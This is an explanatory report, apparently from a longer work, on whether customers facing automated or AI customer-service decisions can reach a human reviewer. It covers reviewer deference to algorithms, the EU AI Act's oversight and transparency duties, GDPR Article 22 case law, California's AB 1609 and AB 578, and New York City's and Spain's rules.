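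### When reviewers do correct mistakes

Some reviewers do find errors instead of deferring to the system. Green cites an evaluation of a child welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the algorithm's mistakes, though this is one study against many.

The outside bodies provide more evidence. Appeals Centre Europe's reviewers don't work for the platforms, and they look at the content before deciding, except in default cases. They apply the platform's own rules, interpreted in light of human rights, and still disagreed with about half of the removals they examined. These were contested cases and reviewers can make mistakes, so the result doesn't mean that half of all removals are wrong, but it shows that an independent person who looks at the evidence often reaches a different conclusion.

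Before User Rights rules on a case, it sends the user's explanation to the platform. In 35.8% of completed cases, the platform then reversed its decision before any ruling. The share was over half at one platform and around 2% at another. The two platforms' cases may have differed, but such a large gap suggests that reversals depend on the company's willingness to reconsider as well as the strength of the complaint.

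*Reviewing the Reviewer* (2026) describes 27 appeals in online retail. Reviewers took an average of 4.9 investigative steps in the 19 appeals they decided in favour of the person appealing, compared with 2.0 in the other eight. With so few cases, this is only suggestive, and reviewers may have documented more when they had to justify a reversal. But if finding a mistake takes more than twice as many steps as confirming a decision, a reviewer with a strict time target will tend to confirm.

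Even expert human reviewers can miss something serious. In the case before the Oversight Board, the journalist complained to employees she knew at Meta, who escalated the account to specialists. The specialists removed an insulting post but missed two death threats, posts that showed a bullseye over her face. Meta found those posts and banned the user only after she complained again.

Independent review is harder to provide inside a company because, as Agarwal and colleagues note, the people who decide appeals share the rules, training and tools behind the original decision. If the rules wrongly treat family videos as suspicious, reviewers may uphold the same mistake every time, and the low number of reversals could make the decisions look accurate.

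A company could measure how much its reviewers defer to the automated system by having a panel with plenty of time pick out 200 wrongful suspensions and 200 justified ones, then mixing these into the reviewers' normal work. For a random half of each group, reviewers would see the system's verdict along with the evidence and the user's explanation. For the other half, they would see only the evidence and explanation. If they recognised 80 of 100 wrongful suspensions without the verdict but only 50 of 100 with it, seeing the verdict would have made them miss 30 more. The company could then hide the verdict until the reviewer had reached a conclusion. It would also need to check the results for justified suspensions, because a reviewer who restored every account would catch every wrongful suspension but also reinstate scammers.

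## Do the EU's human-oversight rules cover customer support?

The human-oversight duty in the EU's AI Act doesn't cover most customer support, because it applies only to high-risk AI systems. Where it does apply, the Act tries to stop overseers from simply deferring to the system, but they work for the company, and customers have no right to speak to them. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives some people a right to have a person step in, but mainly after a fully automated decision with serious consequences.

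### What Article 14 requires

The AI Act divides its duties between providers and deployers, which are defined in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the act. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system under its own authority. If a software company sells a credit-scoring system to a bank, the software company is the provider and the bank is the deployer, but a bank that builds its own system is both.

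Article 14 mainly concerns how the provider designs the system. Paragraph 1 of the official text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively while it is in use. Under paragraph 2, this oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. Paragraph 3 requires oversight to match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build the safeguards in, specify safeguards for the deployer to put in place, or do both.

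Paragraph 4 is the core of the article. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable its overseers to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions
- remain aware of the risk of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation, or bring it to a safe halt with a "stop" button or something similar.

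The clause on automation bias is weak because the studies Green reviewed suggest that awareness alone won't change much. Article 14 doesn't set a minimum time for a review or require companies to measure how often overseers miss mistakes. The clause on overriding is more useful. If a bank employee can see that a refusal is wrong but the software has no way to reverse it, the provider will struggle to show that it complied.

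Paragraph 5 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as facial images. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. No such rule applies to refused loans or benefits.

Article 14 doesn't require the overseer to respond to the person affected. A bank could comply by having an overseer who watches error rates, reverses faulty scores and never speaks to an applicant. The stop button doesn't help an individual customer either, since it halts the system for everyone.

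### What the company using the system must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". A good escalation path needs people with much the same skills, authority and support. The article doesn't define "support", though it could reasonably include enough time to read a case. But deployers remain free to organise their own staff, so they can put qualified overseers in a department that customers can't contact.

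Deployers must also monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk covered by the act, and keep its logs for at least six months. If a system used for a purpose on the act's main high-risk list (Annex III) makes or helps make decisions about people, the deployer must tell them, so they can at least ask what it did.

Article 86, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*, gives a person the right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision on the output of an Annex III system, other than one for critical infrastructure. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect on the person, and they must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision clearly and meaningfully.

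The right to an explanation can apply even if an employee made the final decision. But a company can satisfy it with a letter and doesn't have to reconsider the decision. The official summary in the European Commission's *Article 86* says the right exists only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. An explanation can still make an appeal possible. For example, an applicant who learns that the system used the wrong income can send a payslip.

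### Why most support falls outside the high-risk list

Annex III covers eight broad areas, but only specific uses within each area are high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) call the list exhaustive, though the Commission can amend it through a formal procedure. Classification depends on the system's intended purpose. A retailer's AI agent that tracks parcels and issues refunds doesn't serve a listed purpose, so it isn't high-risk under Annex III even if it treats customers badly. Adding a human reviewer doesn't by itself take a bank's credit-scoring system off the list.

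Customer support comes closest to being on the list in the area of essential services. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page gives worked examples of what is and isn't covered.

| Field | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Loans | Assessing whether an applicant is creditworthy | Helping the applicant with the form; handling a complaint about a refusal |
| Life and health insurance | Assessing an applicant's risk; setting the premium | Deciding whether a health insurance claim is valid and how much to pay |
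| Public benefits | Assessing eligibility; flagging an application for possible fraud | Choosing which official should assess the application |
| Emergency calls | Ranking calls by urgency | Transcribing calls |

For health insurance, the list mentions only risk assessment and pricing. The rules therefore apply when an AI system helps turn away a new customer, but not when it helps refuse a long-standing customer's claim, even though the Commission acknowledges that a claims decision may affect a person's enjoyment of their insurance.

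In lending, whether a customer support agent counts as high-risk depends on whether it takes part in assessing creditworthiness. A bank can have an ordinary AI agent receive complaints about a high-risk decision, but the agent becomes high-risk if it accepts a new payslip and calculates a new score. An ordinary agent that helps with the application may also tell people how particular answers could affect their chances, as long as it plays no part in the assessment. An applicant might take that as a refusal and give up, leaving no decision to explain or contest.

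Under the draft guidelines, companies can't avoid the rules by splitting one system into several parts. Linked components that jointly influence a high-risk decision count as a single system, including AI agents that coordinate with each other. An AI agent that interviews a loan applicant and passes the answers to a scoring model could become part of a high-risk system, even if it looks like a support chatbot.

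Annex III's entry on emotion recognition can also cover phone support. The act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, so a voice agent that detects anger from a caller's tone could be high-risk, while one that looks for angry words in a transcript probably isn't. A company might therefore have to provide human oversight for its emotion-detection software but not for software that refuses refunds.

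The draft guidelines aren't binding. EU AI Regulation Decoded, a newsletter, reports that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. The examples could change, but the human-oversight rules still wouldn't cover an ordinary refund chatbot, because the act itself lists the uses they apply to.

There is a good case for leaving most customer support out of the rules. A shop shouldn't need the same safeguards to answer "Where is my order?" as a bank needs to assess a mortgage. But it is a weakness that the rules depend on a system's purpose and not on its effect on the customer. Even an AI agent for password resets can lock a self-employed person out of the account they use to send invoices.

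### Telling customers they are dealing with AI

Article 50 does apply to ordinary support. If an AI system interacts directly with people, its provider must design it so that users know they are dealing with AI. Lexology's *European Commission Publishes Final Guidelines on AI Transparency Obligations* notes an exception where this is obvious from the circumstances and context. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026).

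Disclosure helps customers decide when to ask for a person and makes them less likely to mistake a fluent apology for an employee's promise. But Article 50 doesn't require the company to have an employee available, so an AI agent can comply with the disclosure rule by introducing itself as AI and still refuse every request for a person.

Deployers must also tell people when they use emotion recognition on them, as SCL's *European Commission publishes guidelines on AI transparency obligations* explains. A company that analyses callers' voices for anger therefore has two things to disclose.

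### Which duties already apply

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems shortly before they were due to begin.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| May 2018 | GDPR Article 22, on automated decisions |
| February 2025 | AI literacy duty for providers and deployers, weakened in July 2026 |
| 2 August 2026 | Article 50 duty to disclose that customers are dealing with AI |
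| 2 December 2027 | Articles 14 and 26, for Annex III systems |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The AI literacy duty covers ordinary customer support too. Companies used to have to ensure that staff who operate AI systems knew enough about them. They now have to take measures to support that knowledge, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes. A company that trains its human agents in what the AI agent tends to get wrong could show a regulator that training as evidence of such measures.

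Some companies had until 2 December 2026 to comply with Article 50, but only with its requirement to add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, says the extension doesn't cover the duty to tell people they are talking to a chatbot.

The high-risk duties had been due on 2 August 2026. They were delayed partly because the technical standards meant to help companies comply weren't ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, says the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

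Many existing systems will be exempt for longer. If a company puts a high-risk system on the market or into service before 2 December 2027, the act applies to its operators only if the design changes significantly after that date. A credit-scoring system launched in November 2027 could stay exempt for years, while an identical one launched in January 2028 would have to comply. Lenders update their models often, so many systems may lose the exemption, but it is unclear how large an update must be to count. Public authorities' systems must comply by the 2030 deadline even if nothing changes.

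The amendment postponed the main high-risk rules in Chapter III but not Article 86, which is in Chapter IX and kept the act's general start date of 2 August 2026. People can therefore formally demand explanations already, but only for decisions that come from high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed. The exemption for older systems may also block a request. If someone invokes Article 86 before December 2027, the company will probably argue that the article doesn't yet apply.

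### The GDPR's right to a person

The AI Act leaves the GDPR in place, and Article 22 of the GDPR already covers some of these decisions. It applies if:

- there is a decision about an individual
- the decision rests solely on automated processing of personal data
- it has a legal effect on the individual or affects them in a similarly significant way.

Article 22 prohibits such decisions unless they are necessary for a contract with the individual, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the individual's explicit consent. A company that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the individual obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must contain suitable safeguards, but Article 22 doesn't specify that these must include human intervention.

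A legal effect changes someone's rights or legal status, for instance by cancelling a contract or denying a benefit that the law grants. Guidance from the EU's data protection authorities lists effects on access to credit, health care, jobs and education as examples of similarly significant ones. Minor inconvenience isn't enough. An AI agent's refusal to waive a €5 delivery fee is an automated decision, but it would hardly meet this test.

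### SCHUFA and the credit score

The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, interpreted Article 22 in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and to delete data she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined how it calculated scores, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

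The Court ruled that calculating the score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise the applicant could be left unprotected, because the agency would say it hadn't decided anything and the lender couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated.

The Court didn't say what percentage of decisions must follow a score for a lender to count as drawing strongly on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. Suppose 1,000 people with low scores apply to a lender, and it refuses 980 of them. The score has effectively determined the outcome of those 980 applications, even if an employee signed every letter. If the lender looked at each applicant's income and savings and accepted 400, it would have a much better argument that its staff made the decisions.

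The ruling doesn't guarantee the applicant access to a person who can grant the loan. An employee at the credit agency may be able to correct the score but can't approve the loan. If the lender's software then issues the refusal, the applicant can argue that this is a second automated decision and ask the lender for a person too.

In February 2025 the Court added a right to a usable explanation, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check suggested that she couldn't afford it. The Court held that she was entitled to know, in understandable terms, which of her data the system had used and how. A complex formula wouldn't be enough. If the company claims a trade secret, an authority or court has to see the information and weigh the customer's right to an explanation against the company's interest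 in secrecy.

This right comes from the GDPR, so it doesn't depend on the AI Act's delayed timetable. But it covers the kind of automated decisions described in Article 22 of the GDPR, while Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions in which an employee played a real part.

### What counts as human involvement

A company can't avoid Article 22 by having an employee routinely confirm the system's result without influencing it, because the decision is still solely automated. The data protection authorities' guidance requires meaningful oversight by someone who considers the relevant data and has the authority and competence to change the decision.

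The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied a similar test to Uber in April 2023, after the company deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had been involved, but the court found their role was little more than symbolic and treated the deactivations as automated decisions. Although the drivers were workers rather than customers, a bank or platform that closes accounts after a few seconds of human review could face the same argument.

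An outsider can rarely tell what kind of review took place. A company's letter may say that "our team" examined the case, and the customer would need records, such as review times, to disprove that claim.

Article 22 doesn't apply if an employee takes a real part in the decision, so a customer who wants to appeal also has no right under it to human intervention afterwards. Suppose a bank's software recommends refusing a loan, and an employee spends ten minutes on the file, misreads a payslip and agrees. The applicant has no right under Article 22 to have someone else correct the mistake. They would have had that right if the refusal had been fully automated and the bank had relied on the contract or on consent.

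### A proposal to loosen Article 22

The Commission proposed new wording for Article 22 in November 2025, as part of the package that also led to the AI Act's delay. The new wording lists the situations in which automated decisions are allowed, instead of prohibiting them with exceptions. It also makes clear that a decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it.

That second change matters more. Under the current wording, a customer can argue that a lender doesn't need to fully automate a refusal, because its staff could assess the application. The proposal would remove that argument but keep the right to human intervention after the decision, so more customers might have to rely on that right.

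The amendments to the AI Act that took effect in July 2026 didn't change Article 22 of the GDPR. The proposal to amend that article is a separate bill, and the current wording applies unless the Parliament and the Council change it.

### Four cases under both laws

Suppose an AI system refuses four customers in the EU, and none of them can persuade the AI agent to change the result.

| Case | AI Act's high-risk duties | GDPR Article 22 |
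|---|---|---|
| Late parcel | No | Usually no |
| Refused loan | Yes for most loans, from December 2027 for new systems | Yes, if software decided alone or the lender relied heavily on a score |
| Blocked bank account | Usually no | Probably, if software alone imposed a serious block |
| Refused welfare benefit | Yes, from December 2027 for new systems and by August 2030 for older ones | Yes, if software decided alone, but another law may set the safeguards |

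A retailer's AI agent refuses to refund a customer €40 for a parcel that is three weeks late. The retailer's software must make clear that she is talking to AI, but neither law requires the retailer to connect her to a person. The refusal doesn't remove any right to a refund she has under consumer law, and €40 is unlikely to be a significant loss. Any right to a human agent would have to come from consumer law. The answer could differ if the parcel contained an expensive wheelchair she needed to get to work, though she would have to argue that the refusal itself seriously affected her.

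If a bank's software automatically rejects an application for a home renovation loan, the applicant can already use Article 22 of the GDPR. If the bank relies on the article's contract exception, the applicant can ask for a person, send missing evidence and contest the result. If the system is new or significantly changed after 2 December 2027, the bank will also have to assign competent people to oversee it, tell applicants that it uses the system, and explain the system's role on request.

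Whether a system is high-risk under the AI Act can depend on the type of loan it handles. The Commission's draft treats mortgages and ordinary consumer credit as essential services, but not holiday loans or premium credit cards. A system isn't high-risk if its provider can show that it is intended only for holiday loans. Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't distinguish between types of loan, although it is harder to call the refusal of a holiday loan a significant effect.

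If software flags a transfer as suspicious and freezes a customer's account two days before the rent is due, that customer may have the most urgent need for a person, but the AI Act offers little help. Its entry on creditworthiness excludes systems for detecting financial fraud. The draft guidelines also exclude systems for detecting money laundering, unless the bank also uses them to assess creditworthiness.

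Article 22 is more likely to help the customer. A block that stops someone from paying rent probably affects them significantly, and if no employee had a real part in it, the decision was solely automated. But the bank may say that a law authorises the block, in which case that law determines the safeguards. It may also argue that the decision wasn't solely automated because an analyst reviewed the alert. If the bank has reported a suspicion of money laundering, it generally can't tell the customer about the report. The customer might therefore reach an employee who knows the reason for the block but can't explain it.

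Timing is another problem, since the bank normally has a month to respond and the rent is due in two days. A block that lasts an hour while an employee checks the payment is much easier to justify than one that lasts three weeks.

The AI Act works well for a case in which a public authority's AI system finds an applicant ineligible for unemployment benefit and an official accepts its recommendation. The system is high-risk even though the official makes the final decision, and it would also be high-risk if it only flagged the application for possible fraud. However, a bank's software for detecting fraud in loan applications can fall outside the Act's list of high-risk systems.

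The applicant may have to wait for this protection, because an authority that already uses such a system has until August 2030 to comply, unless the system's design changes significantly after December 2027. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that this deadline applies to both providers and deployers, so an authority can't leave compliance to its supplier.

Article 22 applies only if the official had no real influence on the result. Refusing a benefit granted by law clearly has a legal effect. But public authorities usually act under a specific law rather than a contract or consent, so Article 22 doesn't itself guarantee the applicant access to a person. The applicant may have a better chance with an ordinary administrative appeal, which can lead to a court that can overturn the refusal whether software or an official made the mistake.

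## Which laws give customers a right to a person, and how strong are they?

Consumer law may entitle a customer to a person when neither the AI Act nor the GDPR does. Until recently it seldom did, but legislators in California, Spain and New York City have considered such a right since 2025. California's Assembly Bill 1609 is the strongest of the American laws. The governor signed it on 28 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

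### What AB 1609 requires

The final text of AB 1609 (GovBuddy, 2026) covers businesses with more than $500 million in gross annual revenue nationwide and customers whose account address is in California. During regular business hours, these businesses must give those customers a simple way to ask for a human agent on every platform where they provide customer service. A menu option is enough, and so is a chatbot or phone system that responds to commonly understood requests.

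Once a customer asks, the business must make a "good faith effort" either to connect them to an agent within 15 minutes or to give them a specific appointment within one business day. After an agent answers, the business must try to keep any further wait under 15 minutes and the total wait, including queues for escalation, under an hour. It may not pass a chatbot off as a human. If it sells online and has a phone line, it must post the number clearly on its website.

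The 15 minutes start when the customer makes the request. That should discourage companies from using the "gatekeeper" instructions that Salesforce suggests, because an AI agent that spends ten minutes collecting details leaves the company five minutes to find somebody. A company whose AI agent keeps offering a person but never connects one would plainly break the law, unless it could blame an outage.

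The law gives customers much less outside business hours. Its definition of those hours mentions ten hours a day over a five-day week or eight hours a day over seven days, either of which is about a third of the week. A customer locked out of an account at 11 p.m. may have to wait until morning for the right to apply. The time limit also doesn't apply to requests by email, web form or voicemail.

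The "good faith effort" requirement is the weakest part of the law. A business meets it by using "commercially reasonable and practicable standards" that it designed and intended to achieve compliance. A company that staffs its phones so that nine callers in ten reach an agent within 15 minutes, while the tenth waits 40, may well be complying, because the law doesn't set a minimum share of customers who must get through in time.

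### Who has no right under it

AB 1609 covers only paid services. It excludes "services or parts of services that offer a free option" with a chance to pay later. This wording allows two readings, and courts may have to choose between them. On a narrow reading, only the free part is exempt, so a music app's subscribers have the right to a person but listeners on its free plan don't. On a broad reading, subscribers lose the right too, because the app offers a free plan.

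Either way, somebody whose free Instagram account Meta has disabled probably can't use the law. Paying for Meta Verified might not help, since it is an upgrade to a free service. A basic PayPal account is also free, so even a Californian in Amy Pollick's position could have trouble using the law.

The law also exempts consumer reporting agencies, which compile the credit files lenders use, and hospitals, including their billing and insurance departments. Telephone and water services are exempt if they comply with the state utility regulator's service rules. Rick Chavez Zbur, the Assembly member who wrote the bill, had named utilities and health care among the areas where failing to reach a person could have serious consequences.

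### How five minutes became 15

The bill was much stricter at first. It would have required a live representative, by chat or phone, within five minutes of a request, according to *Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur Introduces "Right to Human Customer Service" Act*, from his office. It still had that limit in March, when the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, criticised it in *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026). The April version raised the limit to 15 minutes and introduced the good faith standard. The Assembly's privacy committee analysed that version, and the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed the June one.

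| Version | Time to reach a person | Later waits | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 (Reason Foundation) | 5 minutes | 10 minutes in total | $10,000, for repeated failures |
| 14 April (Assembly committee) | 15 minutes, with good faith effort | 15 minutes at a time, one hour in total | $10,000 |
| 25 June (California Senate Judiciary Committee) | 15 minutes or an appointment within one business day, with good faith effort | Same | $5,000, then $10,000 |
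| Final (GovBuddy) | Same | Same | Same |

The April version would also have made companies estimate the wait and let customers choose between text, email and phone. Neither duty survived.

A late change weakened the requirement for how customers ask for a person. In June the way to ask had to be "simple, clear, and conspicuous", but the final text requires only that it be simple. A company can comply by having its AI agent respond to the word "agent", without telling anyone that the word works. This protects customers who think of asking, but it may not protect those who look for a button and don't find one.

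Companies without a telephone line don't have to set one up if customers can reach an agent promptly in some other way. The June text limited this exemption to companies that had no phone service on 1 January 2026, a date already past. The legislature changed the date to 1 January 2027 in the final text, so a company could shut its phone line in the three months after the signing and still qualify.

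Other late changes are more sensible. Pharmacies covered by the state's rules on consulting patients can return a call within one business hour instead, and the final text lists power cuts and telecommunications failures among the emergencies that excuse a company. The concessions gained the bill few votes in the Assembly, which first passed it 56 to 16 and approved the final version 58 to 18.

### What breaking the law would cost

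Only a public prosecutor can enforce AB 1609, so a customer who waits three hours can complain but can't sue under it. The maximum penalty is $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one.

How much that matters depends on what counts as one violation, which the law doesn't define. Suppose a company makes 1,000 Californians wait for hours because it has cut too many staff. If each customer is a separate violation, the maximum is

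$5,000 + 999 × $10,000 = $9,995,000

which is about 2% of revenue for the smallest company covered. If the understaffing counts as a single violation, the maximum is $5,000. The understaffed call centre described earlier, which saved $510 an hour, would earn that back in ten hours.

The California Chamber of Commerce's *AB 1609 (Zbur) Customer Service Chatbots* (2026), a letter on behalf of 19 industry groups, asked the legislature to rule out counting penalties per customer, per interaction or per call. It also asked that companies get a chance to correct a first violation before paying a penalty. The final text includes neither provision, so prosecutors can at least argue for the larger total that counting penalties that way would produce.

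Prosecutors would still have to prove that customers waited. The Reason Foundation pointed out in March that the bill didn't require companies to log or report response times, which would leave the attorney general relying on complaints. The final law doesn't require this either, and it drops the March version's requirement that companies maintain a complaint process. Prosecutors could demand a company's records or make test calls, but only once they suspect a problem.

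### Food delivery: a right to the refund

The California Legislature had already passed a narrower law, *AB-578 Food delivery platforms* (2025). The governor signed it on 6 October 2025, and it has applied since 1 January 2026, according to Tasting Table's *California Cracks Down On Food Delivery Apps In 2026*. Platforms such as DoorDash and Uber Eats may let software handle complaints first. If the software can't address the problem, they must let the customer connect promptly with a human representative, CX Dive reports.

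"Promptly" could mean two minutes or 20. The law also gives customers a right to a person only if the software fails to resolve their problem, whereas under AB 1609 they only have to ask. A platform and a customer may disagree about whether a $5 credit from an AI agent resolves the problem.

AB 578 protects customers better than AB 1609 when an employee can't make exceptions, because it also regulates the refund. If the order is wrong or never arrives, the platform must offer a refund to the original form of payment, not just credit in the app. An employee's inability to make exceptions does less harm when the law already sets what the customer is owed, and if an AI agent pays that refund, the customer doesn't need an employee.

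The hypothetical customer with the missing parcel would be better protected if she were missing a food delivery instead. If she ordered the parcel from a large retailer, AB 1609 lets her talk to a person but doesn't change what the retailer owes her. The food delivery rule works because the disputes are so alike. A legislature could write a similar rule for parcels, but could hardly write one for frozen bank accounts, where someone has to find out what happened.

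The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 578 (Bauer-Kahan)* lists Uber among the bill's supporters, alongside the state's federation of labor unions, while TechNet, a technology lobby, opposed it. The bill also dealt with delivery workers' pay, so Uber's support may have had little to do with customer service.

Vendors of support software expect the law to influence other industries. Vasili Triant, who runs the contact-centre company UJET, told CX Dive that the law should worry service leaders whose customers can't get a simple refund without becoming very frustrated. Triant has a commercial interest in this view because he sells an alternative.

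### New York City's proposed rule

On 20 October 2026, New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection proposed a rule against customer service "doom loops". The mayor's administration called the rule the first of its kind in the country (Sundaram, 2026, *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*), although California's governor had signed AB 1609 three weeks earlier.

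*Mamdani takes on AI chatbot 'doom loops' in New York* (Gold, 2026) reports that businesses would have to connect people quickly to a human agent if a chatbot can't fulfil their requests. Brinsa's more detailed account describes a looser duty, under which the city presumes that a business is engaging in a deceptive and unconscionable practice if it uses an automated system and offers no way to reach a person. The business can try to prove otherwise.

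A business can avoid the presumption by offering a single step, such as pressing 0 or saying "agent", that puts the customer in a queue and gives an estimated wait. If nobody is available or the queue is unreasonably long, it can offer one of seven alternatives instead. These include a callback with a stated timeframe, a contact form, an email address, or just the hours when staff are available. The New Yorker who had to yell at a pharmacy's phone system told the city that a voicemail inbox would have been enough.

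The rule would also go further than AB 1609 in other ways. Samuel Levine, the department's commissioner, said it would apply to any company doing business in the city, so a small shop with a chatbot would have to comply. It would cover old-style phone menus as well as AI agents. Ashurst Perkins Coie's *New York City proposes rules for automated customer service* explains that a business would have to make clear at the start that the customer isn't dealing with a human representative, whereas AB 1609 requires this only if people are likely to be misled.

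It also regulates the quality of automated answers. A business that promises customer service would break the rule if it repeatedly and unreasonably sent people to irrelevant menus or gave them wrong or unresponsive information. This could help customers who never ask for a person. But the meaning of "repeatedly and unreasonably" is open to dispute, and a firm but correct refusal wouldn't break the rule.

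Businesses would have to compile figures at least once a year, including how many interactions were resolved without a transfer and how many involved a customer who had used the system in the previous 72 hours. If a company reported 10,000 interactions, with 8,500 resolved without a transfer and 3,000 from returning customers, the city should doubt the 8,500 figure, because some of those customers may have come back with the same problem. Brinsa notes that the logs would distinguish customers who reached a person from those who only joined a queue, but wouldn't show whether that person fixed anything.

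Fines would start at $525, rise to $1,050 for a second violation and reach $3,500 from the third onwards. Ten violations would cost $29,575, a small sum for a large company. Businesses would also owe restitution to the customers they harmed, which could cost far more if thousands of people had paid a wrong charge they couldn't dispute. A separate clause would stop businesses from using their reliance on technology as a defence to any violation the department enforces.

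The department cannot act against unconscionable practices without a rule, as WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) explains. A city bill introduced on 12 November would remove that requirement. Once a rule is in place, the commissioner can subpoena records and sue for restitution, penalties and an order to change the practice. WilmerHale still described the chatbot rule as a proposal on 17 November, two days before its scheduled public hearing. Levine has promised companies a transition period after the rule takes effect.

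### The federal bill

Congress has also considered a right to a person but has not enacted one. The Keep Call Centers in America Act, which two senators proposed in 2025, would require contact-centre agents to say where they are and whether they are AI. A customer could then ask for a transfer to a call centre in the United States. In June 2026, the California Senate Judiciary Committee listed the bill among federal efforts that had not succeeded.

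The bill is largely about where customer service work is done. A customer talking to a human agent in Manila would gain a right to speak to one in Ohio, who might have the same refund limit. The bill would still help people whom an AI agent can't understand. It concerns live contact, so it has no equivalent of AB 1609's exemption for emails and web forms.

### Consumer law in Europe

Spain's customer service law, Law 10/2025, is closer to AB 1609 than any EU-level law is. It covers large companies and providers of basic services such as energy, water and telecommunications. Customers can insist on a person instead of an automated system, and companies have to answer 95% of calls within three minutes on average. Companies have until late December 2026 to adapt.

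A percentage target is easier to check than a requirement to make a good faith effort. If 12,000 of a company's 100,000 callers wait too long, the company has missed the target, whatever it intended. Spain also sets deadlines for settling complaints, normally 15 working days, so a company can't satisfy the law just by answering the phone, though the deadlines don't guarantee a good answer.

Directive (EU) 2023/2673 gives consumers a right to human intervention when they buy financial services at a distance, for instance through a bank's website. EU countries had to apply it from 19 June 2026. If the seller uses online tools such as chatbots, the consumer can ask for a person before signing and, "in justified cases", afterwards. The person must speak the language the seller used for the pre-contract information.

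The directive's right to a person is part of the seller's duty to explain the product. It helps a customer who wants to know what an insurance policy excludes. A customer whose bank account has been frozen could argue that theirs is a justified case, but even then the directive provides for an explanation and doesn't require the person giving it to unfreeze the account.

Article 12 of the Digital Services Act requires online platforms and other intermediaries to give users a way to contact them "directly and rapidly" that doesn't rely solely on automated tools. Unlike AB 1609, the article covers free services, so it applies to Instagram. But it sets no time limit for replies, and an email address that staff read could be enough. The separate right to appeal is more useful to a suspended user.

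The European Commission has also been preparing a Digital Fairness Act, aimed mainly at manipulative design and other unfair online practices. The Commission's 2026 work programme scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of the year. The Parliament and the Council would still have to agree on a text, so customers can't rely on it yet.

### Does any law require authority?

Laws are good at specifying waiting times and poor at specifying what the person on the other end can do.

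| Law | Finding a person | Getting through | Authority to solve the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 1609 | Simple feature or common phrases | 15 minutes or an appointment within one business day | Not required |
| California AB 578 | Access if automation fails | "Promptly" | Not required, but the law sets the refund |
| New York City's proposed rule | Single step | Estimated wait, or an alternative | Not required |
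| Federal bill | Agent discloses whether it is AI | Transfer to a US call centre on request | Not required |
| Spain's Law 10/2025 | Person on request | 95% of calls within three minutes | Deadline for settling complaints |
| Directive 2023/2673 | Person on request | No fixed limit | To explain the product |
| Digital Services Act, Article 12 | Contact point | "Rapidly" | Not required |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Review of an adverse decision | No fixed limit | Required |

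Only Colorado's law clearly requires that the person be able to change the outcome, and it applies to decisions in fields such as credit and insurance. It is also the only one in the table that requires the person to look at the evidence. Under the others, a company can connect a customer to someone who has never seen the conversation.

Zbur's bill defines a customer service agent broadly enough to include a newly hired contractor who can only read out the order status, although Zbur said that Californians deserve "a real human who can understand their situation and help solve the problem". The California Chamber of Commerce pointed out that some customers need a fraud, technical or language specialist, but the legislature kept the definition. A company can therefore reasonably conclude that any live representative meets the requirement.

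An early draft of AB 578 on the bill-tracking site LegiPlex required platforms to connect the customer with a person "in order to address the concern". That gives the conversation a purpose, though a court might accept that a polite refusal addresses a concern.

There are practical reasons for laws not to require that agents have the authority to grant what customers ask for. A prosecutor can time a call, but would need the company's internal rules to find out what an agent may refund. Companies would also lose a safeguard against fraud if every agent could grant any request, because a scammer would only need to deceive one of them.

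AB 1609 allows 15 minutes to reach an agent and one hour for all waiting, including escalation queues. It doesn't require that any agent the customer reaches be able to grant or refuse the request, so a customer can wait the full hour and speak to three people, none of whom can approve a $40 refund. The legislature could have required companies to connect the customer to someone with that authority before the hour runs out. That would have been a workable compromise, because companies could still have kept a first tier of agents with limited powers.

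### The case for a mandate

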